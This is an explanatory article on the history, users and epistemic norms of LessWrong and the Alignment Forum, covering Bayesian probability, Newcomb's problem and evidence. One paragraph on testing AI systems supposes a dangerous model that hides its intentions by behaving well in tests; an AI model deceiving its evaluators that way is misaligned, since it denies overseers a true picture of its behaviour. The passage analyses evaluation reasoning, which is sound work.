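# Epistemic Standards on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

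## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the people who use them

LessWrong is an internet forum and community blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site that opened in 2018 for technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. The two sites share user accounts, and everything members post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

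The people who gathered around LessWrong call themselves rationalists. They think people can learn to reason better by following explicit norms about evidence, confidence and disagreement, such as stating how sure they are as a number. Their use of the name is unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Much early alignment research appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, often without going through a journal, and readers there judged it partly by those norms.

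### From Overcoming Bias to the Alignment Forum

Around 2001 Yudkowsky started SL4, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, other participants' reasoning frustrated him. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given new evidence. He then withdrew to work on AI safety directly but made less progress than he wanted, so he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required until there was a community that could sustain itself and keep producing new researchers.

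His main reason for joining the two subjects was the lack of experiments. In the 2000s nobody could build a machine more intelligent than a person and watch what it did, and if such a machine were as dangerous as Yudkowsky feared, a failed test might leave nobody to learn from it. In most sciences a wrong idea does little harm because sooner or later an experiment refutes it. Anyone judging the danger of future AI had to rely on argument, and a mistake in the argument could go uncorrected for years. Careful reasoning without feedback also goes wrong, so one can accept his reason and still doubt the remedy. Researchers now routinely run experiments on capable AI systems, but the community's norms took shape before they could.

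In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky posted almost daily. His essays on reasoning from 2006 to 2009, known as the Sequences, became the community's founding text and were later published as a book. In February 2009 he used them as the initial content for a new site, LessWrong, where readers could write their own posts and vote on other people's. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Some histories give March 2009 as LessWrong's founding date because, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky started the site in February but opened posting to everyone only on 5 March.

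LessWrong grew quickly and was busiest between 2011 and 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at its height. From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction whose hero applies the lessons of the Sequences to magic. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the story.

LessWrong's writers then began to leave, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most popular contributors, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), in 2013. Contributors to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, say that Yudkowsky had by then turned mainly to fiction. According to LessWrong's own account, the site had won his institute enough supporters for him to return to AI research. The same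 account says that people also left because community life in the San Francisco Bay Area took up more of their time, and because prominent writers wanted somewhere they could write without asking whether a topic was allowed.

Volunteers maintained LessWrong until 2017, when a team under Oliver Habryka took over, rewrote the software from scratch and relaunched the site late that year as LessWrong 2.0. In *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the new team describes itself as the site's first full-time developers and reports that activity recovered after the relaunch. The team and the EA Forum's contributors date the rebuild to 2017, though some accounts put it in 2018, together with the opening of the Alignment Forum.

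The Alignment Forum also had a predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for highly technical discussion of AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found, had run it since about 2015. The forum was named after agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Raymond Arnold wrote that it needed replacing because it was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join, and because the field had widened and agent foundations was only one approach in it. He also thought researchers needed a semi-private place to talk, although much of LessWrong's value had come from holding such discussions where newcomers could read them. As a compromise, posts on the new forum were cross-posted to LessWrong.

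The EA Forum's contributors date the Alignment Forum's beta version to 10 July 2018 and its official launch to 29 October. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) confirmed that the new site would replace MIRI's own. The developers had considered how a young field sets its standards. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they expected an online forum to do peer review faster and more thoroughly. The forum opened with between 50 and 100 members, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few university centres. When the team asked 34 invited researchers what they hoped to read, new mathematical theory scored 4.4 on a five-point scale and new machine-learning research scored 4.2. Nearly three years later, the site's *Welcome & FAQ!* reported that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and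 9,000 comments.

### Who runs the forums and who uses them

Habryka's team first worked under the legal umbrella of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches rationalist techniques. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and later became a separate charity, according to Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, an appeal for grants. Lightcone owns and runs both forums, and it also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley.

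Lightcone Infrastructure depends on donations. Its December 2025 appeal put spending for the year at $3.1 million after subtracting income from the campus, named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the only large foundation still able to support it, and warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Both forums were still running in late 2026.

Sceptics who post on the Alignment Forum are writing on a site whose owner, Lightcone, has taken a public position in the debate about AI. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and helped to market *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's book on the danger of superhuman AI. In the same appeal, it describes itself as a leader of the rationality and AI safety communities.

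LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in earlier years. Users published 748 posts in November 2025. That month was unusual because Lightcone was hosting a residency whose participants had to publish every day, and they wrote almost 30% of the posts.

The community's unofficial 2024 survey gives the fullest recent picture of the users. Its 279 respondents had an average age of 32. About half lived in the United States, 92% were male at birth and 78% were white and non-Hispanic. Computing was the field of work or study for 58%, including 15% in AI. About 70% had at least a bachelor's degree, but only 9% had a PhD, which is relevant when rationalists compare their forums with academic review. In politics, 36% chose the label "liberal" and 28% "libertarian". Sixty-four percent were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual. Four in ten had read all or nearly all of the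 Sequences.

These figures describe only the people who answer surveys. More than a quarter of the respondents had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page, a share the organiser thought far too high for users as a whole. Participation fell from 3,083 people in 2016 to 61 in 2020, then rose to 558 in 2023. The next round, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), stayed open into January 2026. Readers of Alexander's blog, who answer its survey in the thousands, are somewhat older. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* gives their average age in 2025 as 37.6, compared with 50.0 for respondents to the main social survey of American adults.

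It is harder to measure how much of LessWrong is now about AI. On the site's list of popular posts from 2025, three of eight consecutive titles are about AI: an argument about the danger of superhuman systems, a warning to people who believe they have "awoken" ChatGPT, and research on the inner workings of a language model. The other five include a defence of eating meat and a report on the taste of bear fat with honey. Eight titles are far too few to estimate a percentage, but the mixture fits what users say. The organiser of the 2024 survey skips most of the AI posts, assumes that somebody else reads only those, and remarks that the two of them see rather different websites. Answers to the survey's question about what was worst about LessWrong also included complaints about too much AI.

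### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers

The rationalist community, effective altruism and AI safety are distinct, though outsiders often treat them as one group. The rationalist community formed around an interest in how to think well, which its members apply to anything from quantum physics to dating. Effective altruism, which got its name in 2011, is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and then do it. Its causes include global health, farm animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival. AI safety is a professional field that employs people at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. A researcher can spend a career in it without having read the Sequences or given a tenth of their income to charity.

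The 2024 survey asked respondents which communities they belonged to, so the overlap is measurable from the LessWrong side.

| Community | Member | "Sorta" | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 45.5% | 42.4% | 12.1% |
| Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten | 33.1% | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Effective altruism | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% |
| AI alignment | 23.8% | 28.8% | 47.3% |

Nearly half of these respondents placed themselves outside AI alignment, and fewer than half called themselves full members even of LessWrong. LessWrong's ties to effective altruism have loosened. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 the figure was 8.2%.

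The best evidence of LessWrong's influence on AI safety comes from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. It asked about 350 people whom it considered to be doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, including AI, to choose up to four influences that had mattered most to them. In the results that Lightcone Infrastructure reproduces, about 45 people chose Yudkowsky's writing and about 40 chose the rest of LessWrong, while 125 chose 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the effective altruism movement. So LessWrong brought many people into the field, though it was one route among several. The foundation picked the respondents itself, and a sample of everyone who works on AI safety might give quite different results. Lightcone also makes the larger claim that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced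 the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, but it made this claim while asking for money, and the claim would be difficult to check.

### Degrees of belief and cognitive biases

Most people first meet probability as frequency. A fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads because, over many tosses, about half do. Rationalists mostly use the word in its Bayesian sense, as a measure of how strongly a person believes something, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). This kind of probability can apply to an event that will happen only once, or to a fact that is already settled but unknown to the speaker. The 2024 survey, for example, asked how likely it is that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and the middle half of the answers ran from 20% to 75%. Nobody can count how often many-worlds turns out true across a series of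 universes. Each answer reflects what one respondent knows and how they interpret it, so people with different information can reasonably give different answers. Some statisticians object that this makes probability subjective. The usual reply is that degrees of belief must still obey rules. Suppose someone is 70% sure of rain tomorrow. They should think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If they are also 50% sure that it will stay dry, they should pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in that case. The two tickets cost $1.20 together, but only one will pay, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. To avoid this, the probabilities of a thing and its opposite must add up to 1. Beliefs can follow this rule and still be wrong, as when someone is 99% sure of rain in the Sahara and 1% sure of a dry day.

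A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that people tend to make in the same direction. Averaging many judgements largely removes random mistakes but not biases. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began studying such errors systematically in the 1970s, and Yudkowsky drew heavily on their work in the Sequences. Their best-known example concerns Linda, a fictional woman with a past in left-wing protest. Many people judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. The organiser of the 2024 survey tested respondents for it without telling them. One group gave separate probabilities for an outcome of Donald Trump's tariffs and an outcome of the US government's cost-cutting drive, and a second group gave a single probability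 that both would happen. The averages were 36.4% for the tariff outcome, 23.1% for the cost-cutting outcome and 25.9% for both together. The average for both should have been no higher than 23.1%. But the median answer was 20% both for the cost-cutting outcome alone and for the pair, and with only about a hundred widely scattered answers to each question, a gap of under three points could easily be chance.

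## What rationalists mean by rationality

Yudkowsky gave the community's standard definitions in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009), one of the Sequences. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", and instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". He compares beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. Someone whose map shows a bookcase where there is none will walk over to fetch a book and be disappointed. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that lead to outcomes the person ranks higher. Yudkowsky sometimes calls this "winning", though he adds that people's values can include the welfare of others, so winning need not mean beating anybody.

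Neither definition requires a person to suppress emotion the way Mr Spock does in *Star Trek*. Yudkowsky counts hunches, urges and perceptions among the things that can represent the world well or badly. The definitions also leave open what a person should value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who most wants to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Philosophers who think that what people ought to do depends on their desires have to say that he ought to press the button, while those who think it depends on what is valuable can deny this. Read literally, Yudkowsky's definition makes pressing the button instrumentally rational, because it refers only to the person's own values.

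### Probability theory and decision theory

Psychologists who call a judgement irrational need a standard to judge it by. Yudkowsky says they use probability theory for beliefs and decision theory for actions. His example for beliefs resembles the case of Linda, the supposed feminist bank teller. Someone rates "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". Let A stand for "Bill plays jazz" and B for "Bill is an accountant". If Bill plays jazz, he either is an accountant or is not, so

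P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B), and no probability is below zero, so P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Suppose there is a 5% chance that Bill plays jazz, and a 60% chance that he is an accountant if he does. The probability of both is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. Even if every jazz player were an accountant, the probability of both would be only 5%. Adding that Bill is an accountant can therefore make the description sound more like him without making it more probable.

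Decision theory adds utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose that getting soaked lowers someone's utility by 10 units and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 1. If the chance of rain is 30%, going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 3, so they should take it. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 0.5, so they should leave it at home. Yudkowsky calls beliefs and decisions that obey these rules "Bayesian", after the theorem for revising beliefs.

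He wants to keep the word "rational" for general claims about ways of thinking. "It's rational to eat vegetables" means little more than that vegetables are good for you. But stating the rule about expected utility requires some word for the standard it describes.

### Why the rules do not settle the matter

Yudkowsky remarks that LessWrong could have been a single page of axioms if people could just follow the mathematics. Nobody can do the full calculation for most real problems. A complete set of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion entries, one for each combination of answers. People therefore need other skills, such as noticing their own biases and avoiding self-deception, and most of the Sequences deal with those.

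Experts also disagree in some cases about what the rules mean. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of a player. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. The player may take both boxes or only box B. If Omega predicted that the player would take only box B, it has put $1 million in that box. Otherwise, it has left box B empty. Omega has been right on all 100 occasions so far, and it flies away before the player chooses.

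| | Omega predicted "only B" | Omega predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more in either column, and nothing the player does now can change the column. The case for taking only box B is that the choice is evidence of what Omega predicted. If Omega is right 99% of the time, players who take only B receive $990,000 on average and players who take both receive $11,000. By this calculation, taking only B is better as long as Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

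Causal and evidential decision theorists both maximise expected utility, but they calculate it with different probabilities. Causal decision theorists treat everything the choice cannot affect as fixed, including the contents of box B. Evidential decision theorists use the probability that box B is full given the player's choice. Yudkowsky rejected the causal theory, which he described as the dominant view among specialists.

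Yudkowsky argues that Omega pays for a choice, however the player arrives at it. If Omega rewarded a particular gene, players without the gene could fairly complain. But anyone can choose to take just box B, so a player who takes both boxes and then envies the millionaires envies a choice they could have made. He thinks a rational person should never end up envying someone else's choice.

He also quotes the best-known defence of taking both boxes, by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes both, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel admits that she would be better off as the type of person who leaves the $1,000, because the predictor would then have given her the million. But she is not that type, and since the other box was empty, leaving the $1,000 would have made her poorer. She wishes she had had Irene's options but does not think she chose badly. *On Functional Decision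 Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, criticises a theory that Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, and makes the point with two transparent boxes. A player who can see all the money gains $1,000 for certain by taking both. People who would leave the $1,000 still end up richer as a group, because the predictor favours them, but Schwarz considers their choice irrational.

Even causal decision theorists agree that a player who could bind themselves before the prediction should commit to taking only box B. They and their opponents still disagree about whether to judge an act by what it causes or by how well people disposed to act that way do. People who take one box end up richer, but this cannot settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about whether it matters. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not refuted the causal theory.

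### "Rationalists should win"

The slogan that rationalists should win comes from Newcomb's problem. In *Rationality is systematized winning* (2009), Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted to stop people who lose again and again from taking comfort in having reasoned properly and blaming an unfair world. He thought that if supposedly irrational people predictably and repeatedly do better, it is time to reconsider what counts as rational. Many readers instead took the slogan as a promise that rationalists would be successful. In 2023 he wrote that he should have said, in more technical language, that how much people are winning limits how rational they can claim to have been.

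Commenters on the essay objected that a rational agent maximises expected performance, and that actual performance also depends on luck and the information available. LessWrong users have repeatedly pointed out that a rational process guarantees neither true beliefs nor success, and that true beliefs or success do not prove the process was rational. A gambler who bets on number 12 at roulette on a whim and wins has not become a better decision-maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opposite case, in which a woman who wants a gin and tonic pours from a bottle that she believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Her action fits her beliefs and desires, though it will not get her what she wants.

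LessWrong's moderators now give newcomers a definition of rationality that allows for luck. They treat truth as a property of beliefs and rationality as a property of reasoning processes, with a more rational process tending to arrive at true beliefs and good decisions more often. The word "systematically" in Yudkowsky's definitions also allows for luck. One user objected to simply counting successes, because a person who spends all day proving theorems and leaves practical matters to experts may hold more true beliefs and make fewer bad decisions than somebody who takes on hard and uncertain problems. Calling the theorem-prover more rational for that reason would be odd. The comparison makes sense only if both processes face the same questions with the same information.

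Raymond Arnold, who announced the Alignment Forum's beta version, objects to the slogan on practical grounds in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* (2023). Sometimes the way to win is to copy the neighbours and work hard. Success in life is also a slow and noisy signal, so it is weak evidence of whether a given reasoning technique works. He prefers to define rationality as the study of ways of thinking that produce better beliefs and decisions, and expects it to matter most where information is scarce and common wisdom is inadequate. He sees no strong reason to believe that LessWrong's users are especially good at winning in general.

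One commenter on *No, really, why aren't rationalists winning?* wanted to drop the slogan, saying that a suggestion about decision theory had turned into excitement about personal success. *Why is LW not about winning?*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, takes the other side, arguing that people who want to solve the alignment problem should care about the most efficient way to do it.

A more basic objection is that winning cannot tell people which rules of reasoning to adopt. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) consider four possible meanings of the word. It could mean avoiding choices that are certain to leave a person worse off, but many incompatible sets of beliefs pass that test, including near-certainty of rain in the Sahara. It could mean doing well in the long run, but the mathematical results about this assume unlimited chances to try again. It could mean using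 whatever has worked before, but past success is a guide only if the same causes are still operating. Reasons for thinking so eventually rest on a principle such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, and defending that principle by its past success is circular. Finally, people may say that a rule wins when it recommends what they already felt was right, but then they are no longer judging it by its consequences. Clifton and DiGiovanni are AI safety researchers, and they are concerned with outcomes too far in the future for anyone to observe. Someone who forecasts next week's sales can usefully check their methods against the results, even if the choice of methods also rests on assumptions.

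### Do true beliefs help people get what they want?

Rationalists usually treat the two kinds of rationality as allies. The argument goes like this:

1. People choose actions for the results they expect.
2. Those expectations rest on their beliefs about the world.
3. The results depend on how the world is, whatever anyone believes about it.
4. So people with more accurate beliefs will, on average, choose actions that serve their values better.

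In the umbrella example, someone who puts the chance of rain at 5% when the evidence supports 30% will leave the umbrella at home and get wet too often. A commenter on *Rationality is systematized winning* suggested that maximising expected success is instrumentally rational only if the expectations are epistemically rational. Otherwise people could raise their expected winnings by persuading themselves that a lottery ticket was likely to win.

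Forming accurate beliefs also depends on choosing well which questions to investigate and when to stop, because investigation takes time and effort. A person who never plays chess gains little from accurate beliefs about chess openings. So the argument supports accuracy about things that bear on one's decisions, rather than about everything.

Its weak point is the third premise, because beliefs can themselves affect results. In *Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality* (2026), the LessWrong user alseph imagines a box that will contain a diamond only if its owner believes it will. Rationalists use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people hold it, such as the belief that a bank is about to collapse. A concern for accuracy can't tell the owner of the box what to believe, because either belief would turn out to be right. The owner can therefore prefer the diamond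 without sacrificing accuracy, although people cannot believe things at will.

The same post has another example that is harder to deal with. Suppose people who believe they will become millionaires do so, and people who believe they will become trillionaires end up with $100 billion. The second group is wrong by a factor of ten but 100,000 times richer than the first, who were right. Here epistemic and instrumental rationality really do conflict. alseph argues that Yudkowsky's advice never to envy a choice doesn't help, because people can't just choose what to believe.

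Comforting falsehoods raise the same difficulty. In another of alseph's examples, nobody in a society intentionally harms another person, because everyone believes that the punishment is eternal. The belief would have this effect even if it were false. One commenter replied that people who deliberately adopt a false belief can no longer check whether it is helping, because they no longer know that it is false. Another pointed out that those who decide which falsehoods others should believe will pick ones that suit themselves. When people ask Arnold whether it can be rational to believe false things, he answers "maybe, for some people" and advises great caution. He worries more about groups, because the founders may be able to judge when to set accuracy aside, but later recruits who came for the benefits will be less able to tell whether they are getting any.

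These replies show that useful falsehoods have drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks always outweigh the benefits. Accurate beliefs therefore generally help people succeed, with some exceptions. The exceptions are hard to exploit on purpose, because a person who sees that believing a falsehood would help them usually knows it is false.

### Simple rules of thumb

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects probability theory and decision theory as the right standard for human thinking. He judges a method by how well it suits the environment in which people use it, an approach known as ecological rationality. In one of his examples, a fielder catches a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without estimating the ball's speed or path. Another, the "take-the-best" rule, is a way to guess which of two cities is larger. A person checks the clues in order of reliability,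 decides on the first one that distinguishes the cities, and ignores the rest.

In the 1990s Gigerenzer's group compared this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was slightly more accurate on new ones. Regression estimates a weight for every clue, and when data are scarce those weights partly reflect chance features of the sample. Gigerenzer also disputes what the conjunction experiments show. In everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible", and far fewer people make the mistake when experimenters ask how many out of 100 people fit each description.

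Yudkowsky could accept all of these findings, since he already agrees that nobody can carry out the full calculation. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* he distinguishes laws from tools. A straight line is the shortest path between two points, even for somebody in a maze who cannot walk through the walls. Similarly, the laws of probability limit how well any method can do, but they are not themselves a method. Statisticians use those laws to explain why simple rules do well on small samples. This distinction answers the claim that the standard is wrong, but it does not help anyone decide which rule of thumb to use. Gigerenzer's experiments are more informative than the axioms for that decision, and they also count against the assumption that more calculation brings better judgement.

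### Choosing how to frame a problem

David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI from MIT, criticises rationalism for neglecting how people decide what the problem is and which distinctions matter, which they must do before a formal method can be of any use. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, on his website Meaningness, he uses "rationality" for systematic, formal methods and "rationalism" for exaggerated claims about their power. He calls informal reasoning about how best to use such methods "meta-rationality".

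Chapman's example in *Making meta-rationality available* is a software team that argues at length about what a "product" is. If a shop sells the same shirt in five sizes, the team has to decide whether that is one product or five, and the database can't provide the answer because the team hasn't designed it yet. An impatient colleague thinks the argument is a waste of time, because a product is just a database object that ten lines of code will create. Chapman's lessons in *How To Think Real Good* include that formulating problems is as important as solving them, that it takes careful informal observation, and that Bayesian statistics is only a tiny part of what people need. Chapman (2024) wrote in *Meta-rational practices* that there is no technical manual for meta-rationality and that there cannot be one.

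The criticism does apply to Bayesian reasoning. The rule for revising probabilities needs a list of hypotheses, which someone has to write. In principle, the list could include every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight on simpler ones, but nobody could run that calculation. *Metarationality* (2017) quotes a LessWrong commenter, Viliam, who explained the difference in terms of maps. Rationalists hope that one map will eventually match the territory if they keep correcting it. Meta-rationalists doubt that anyone can correct a single map well enough or fast enough, so they keep several and switch between them.

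Chapman objects to the claim that there is an ultimate criterion for correct thinking. Yudkowsky again distinguishes a law from a tool, replying that such a criterion can exist even if no one has a procedure for meeting it. Other LessWrong users say that rationality, as they understand it, already includes choosing a good framing. Chapman partly agrees. His main target is an older philosophical tradition, and he considers much of the community's best work meta-rational.

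The dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but there is also a practical problem. A commenter on *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* wrote that people need a way to frame a problem before they can choose under uncertainty, and that progress on a deeply confusing research question consists mostly of finding one. The commenter thought the Sequences make these two activities look more alike than they are. The LessWrong post *Meta-rationality and frames* describes a similar difficulty in charitable giving. Funders could compare the expected utility of projects within one worldview, but not across worldviews that valued very different things, so they gave each worldview its own budget.

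## What counts as evidence and how far it should move a belief

Rationalists call an observation evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of the evidence. Even a striking observation is no evidence if its ratio is 1.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

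Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E, with the bar meaning "given",

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H and E) equals P(H) × P(E | H), and P(not H and E) equals P(not H) × P(E | not H). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of H given E.

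Suppose a factory makes 10,000 engine parts and 100 of them have a hidden crack. An ultrasound scan flags 80% of the cracked parts and 10% of the sound ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. When the scan flags a part, the odds of a crack rise from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%. The probability is still low because sound parts are so common that the scan flags 990 of them. If an X-ray has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the scan's, the odds of a crack in a part that both tests flag are 64 to 99, or about 39%.

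But a scratch on the surface might make both tests flag a sound part. Suppose the X-ray flags 40%, instead of 10%, of the sound parts that the scan has flagged. Its likelihood ratio for parts the scan has flagged is then only 2, and if it always agrees with the scan, it adds no evidence.

| | Cracked parts | Sound parts | Probability of a crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
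| Scan flags the part | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| Both tests flag it, independent errors | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| Both tests flag it, scratches often fool both | 64 | 396 | 14% |
| Both tests flag it, tests always agree | 80 | 990 | 7% |

Ten newspaper articles that all repeat one press release provide little more evidence than one of them, as with tests that always agree. In a discussion of *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, blamed much overconfidence on people combining many small pieces of information and overlooking the correlations between them. Beri rarely uses Bayes' theorem at work because Beri finds it very hard to apply usefully.

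The strength of evidence depends only on the ratio between how likely it is if the belief is true and how likely it is if the belief is false. In an example from *Introduction to Bayes' Rule*, one medical test flags 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, while another flags 60% and 20%. With either test, a positive result is three times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. If 20% of the patients are sick, a positive result from either test raises the probability of sickness to 43%.

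Improbable hypotheses need a great deal of evidence. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take*, Yudkowsky imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. Ten independent boxes would all beep for only about one losing ticket in a million, but that is still well over a hundred losing tickets. Rationalists often measure evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds, because bits from independent sources can be added. Each beep supplies two bits, and it takes 14 boxes to bring the odds of winning to 2 to 1.

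A commenter on that essay pointed out that a scientific result is usually weaker evidence than its statistics suggest, because the experiment may have been faulty. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing its result by luck, but one experiment in 50 has a hidden flaw that produces the result anyway. If the hypothesis is false, the probability of the result is about 2.1%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 48. Recruiting more subjects will not raise that limit, but a replication by another laboratory will if it does not repeat the flaw.

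### Conservation of expected evidence

A person who is about to look for evidence can work out in advance how each possible result should change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* lists the relevant identity among the basic properties of conditional probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

A person's current belief is the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. Yudkowsky named this "conservation of expected evidence". Statisticians know it as a case of the law of iterated expectations.

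Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague is about to resign. They see a 30% chance that the colleague will cancel a training course this week, and a cancellation would raise their belief to 50%. If x is their belief when the week passes without a cancellation, then

0.20 = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × x,

so x is about 7%. They cannot go up to 50% on a cancellation and stay at 20% otherwise. The average of those two later beliefs is 29%, so a person who planned to react that way should already be at 29%.

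A belief's current probability should equal the average of its probabilities after seeing E and after not seeing E, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if seeing E would raise the probability, not seeing E must lower it, and the two can't both count as support. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described courts that made this mistake. They took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. They also took both fear and calm in a prisoner as proof that she was a witch.

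People who test AI systems can fall into the same error. If a model behaves badly in a test, they conclude that it is dangerous. If it behaves well, they may say that a dangerous model would hide its intentions, and conclude the same thing. That possibility is a good reason to give good behaviour little weight, but good behaviour is evidence of danger only if dangerous models behave well more often than safe ones. Suppose dangerous models pass 90% of tests and safe ones pass 99%. If the probability that a model is dangerous starts at 20%, a pass lowers it to 18.5% and a failure raises it to 71%.

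People can sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move without breaking the rule. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski rejects the common version, which says they never can. Someone who is 95% sure of a universal law might see a 2% chance that the next experiment will turn up a counterexample. They can be 98% sure that their confidence will rise, but only to about 97%, whereas a counterexample would take it to zero. Demski also points out that the alternative to finding evidence is often hearing nothing, which may mean very little. If the colleague had only a 1% chance of cancelling the course, not seeing a cancellation would lower the belief in a resignation from 20% to 19.7%.

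In theory, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If someone at 1% thought they had a 60% chance of ever reaching 2%, their average later belief would be at least 1.2%, so they should already be above 1%. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applies these limits to AI. Carlsmith had noticed people, including himself, becoming much more worried whenever a better model came out, although they could have predicted that models would improve.

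Carlsmith allows that some people who are not very worried now should expect to become more worried. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive by a certain date and a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 4%, and they can be 80% sure that it will rise to 5%.

Yudkowsky described learning about a subject and realising that almost any specific fact would have moved his opinion in the same direction. This seemed to break the rule, as a LessWrong reader noted in *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”*, but Yudkowsky was describing a mistake he could see only in hindsight. Someone who can predict which way the facts will move their opinion should change it before learning them.

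### Beliefs that rule something out

Nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for a hypothesis that implies nothing in particular. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky advises people to ask what each of their beliefs leads them to expect and, better still, what it rules out. Two people might argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it. If they had left a recorder in the forest, both would expect to hear the same thing on the tape, so they disagree only about the meaning of "sound". In another example, a professor teaches that a novelist is "retropositional" because his books show "alienated resublimation", and can explain each term only by the other. The students can repeat this in an exam, but they learn nothing from it about what to expect in the books.

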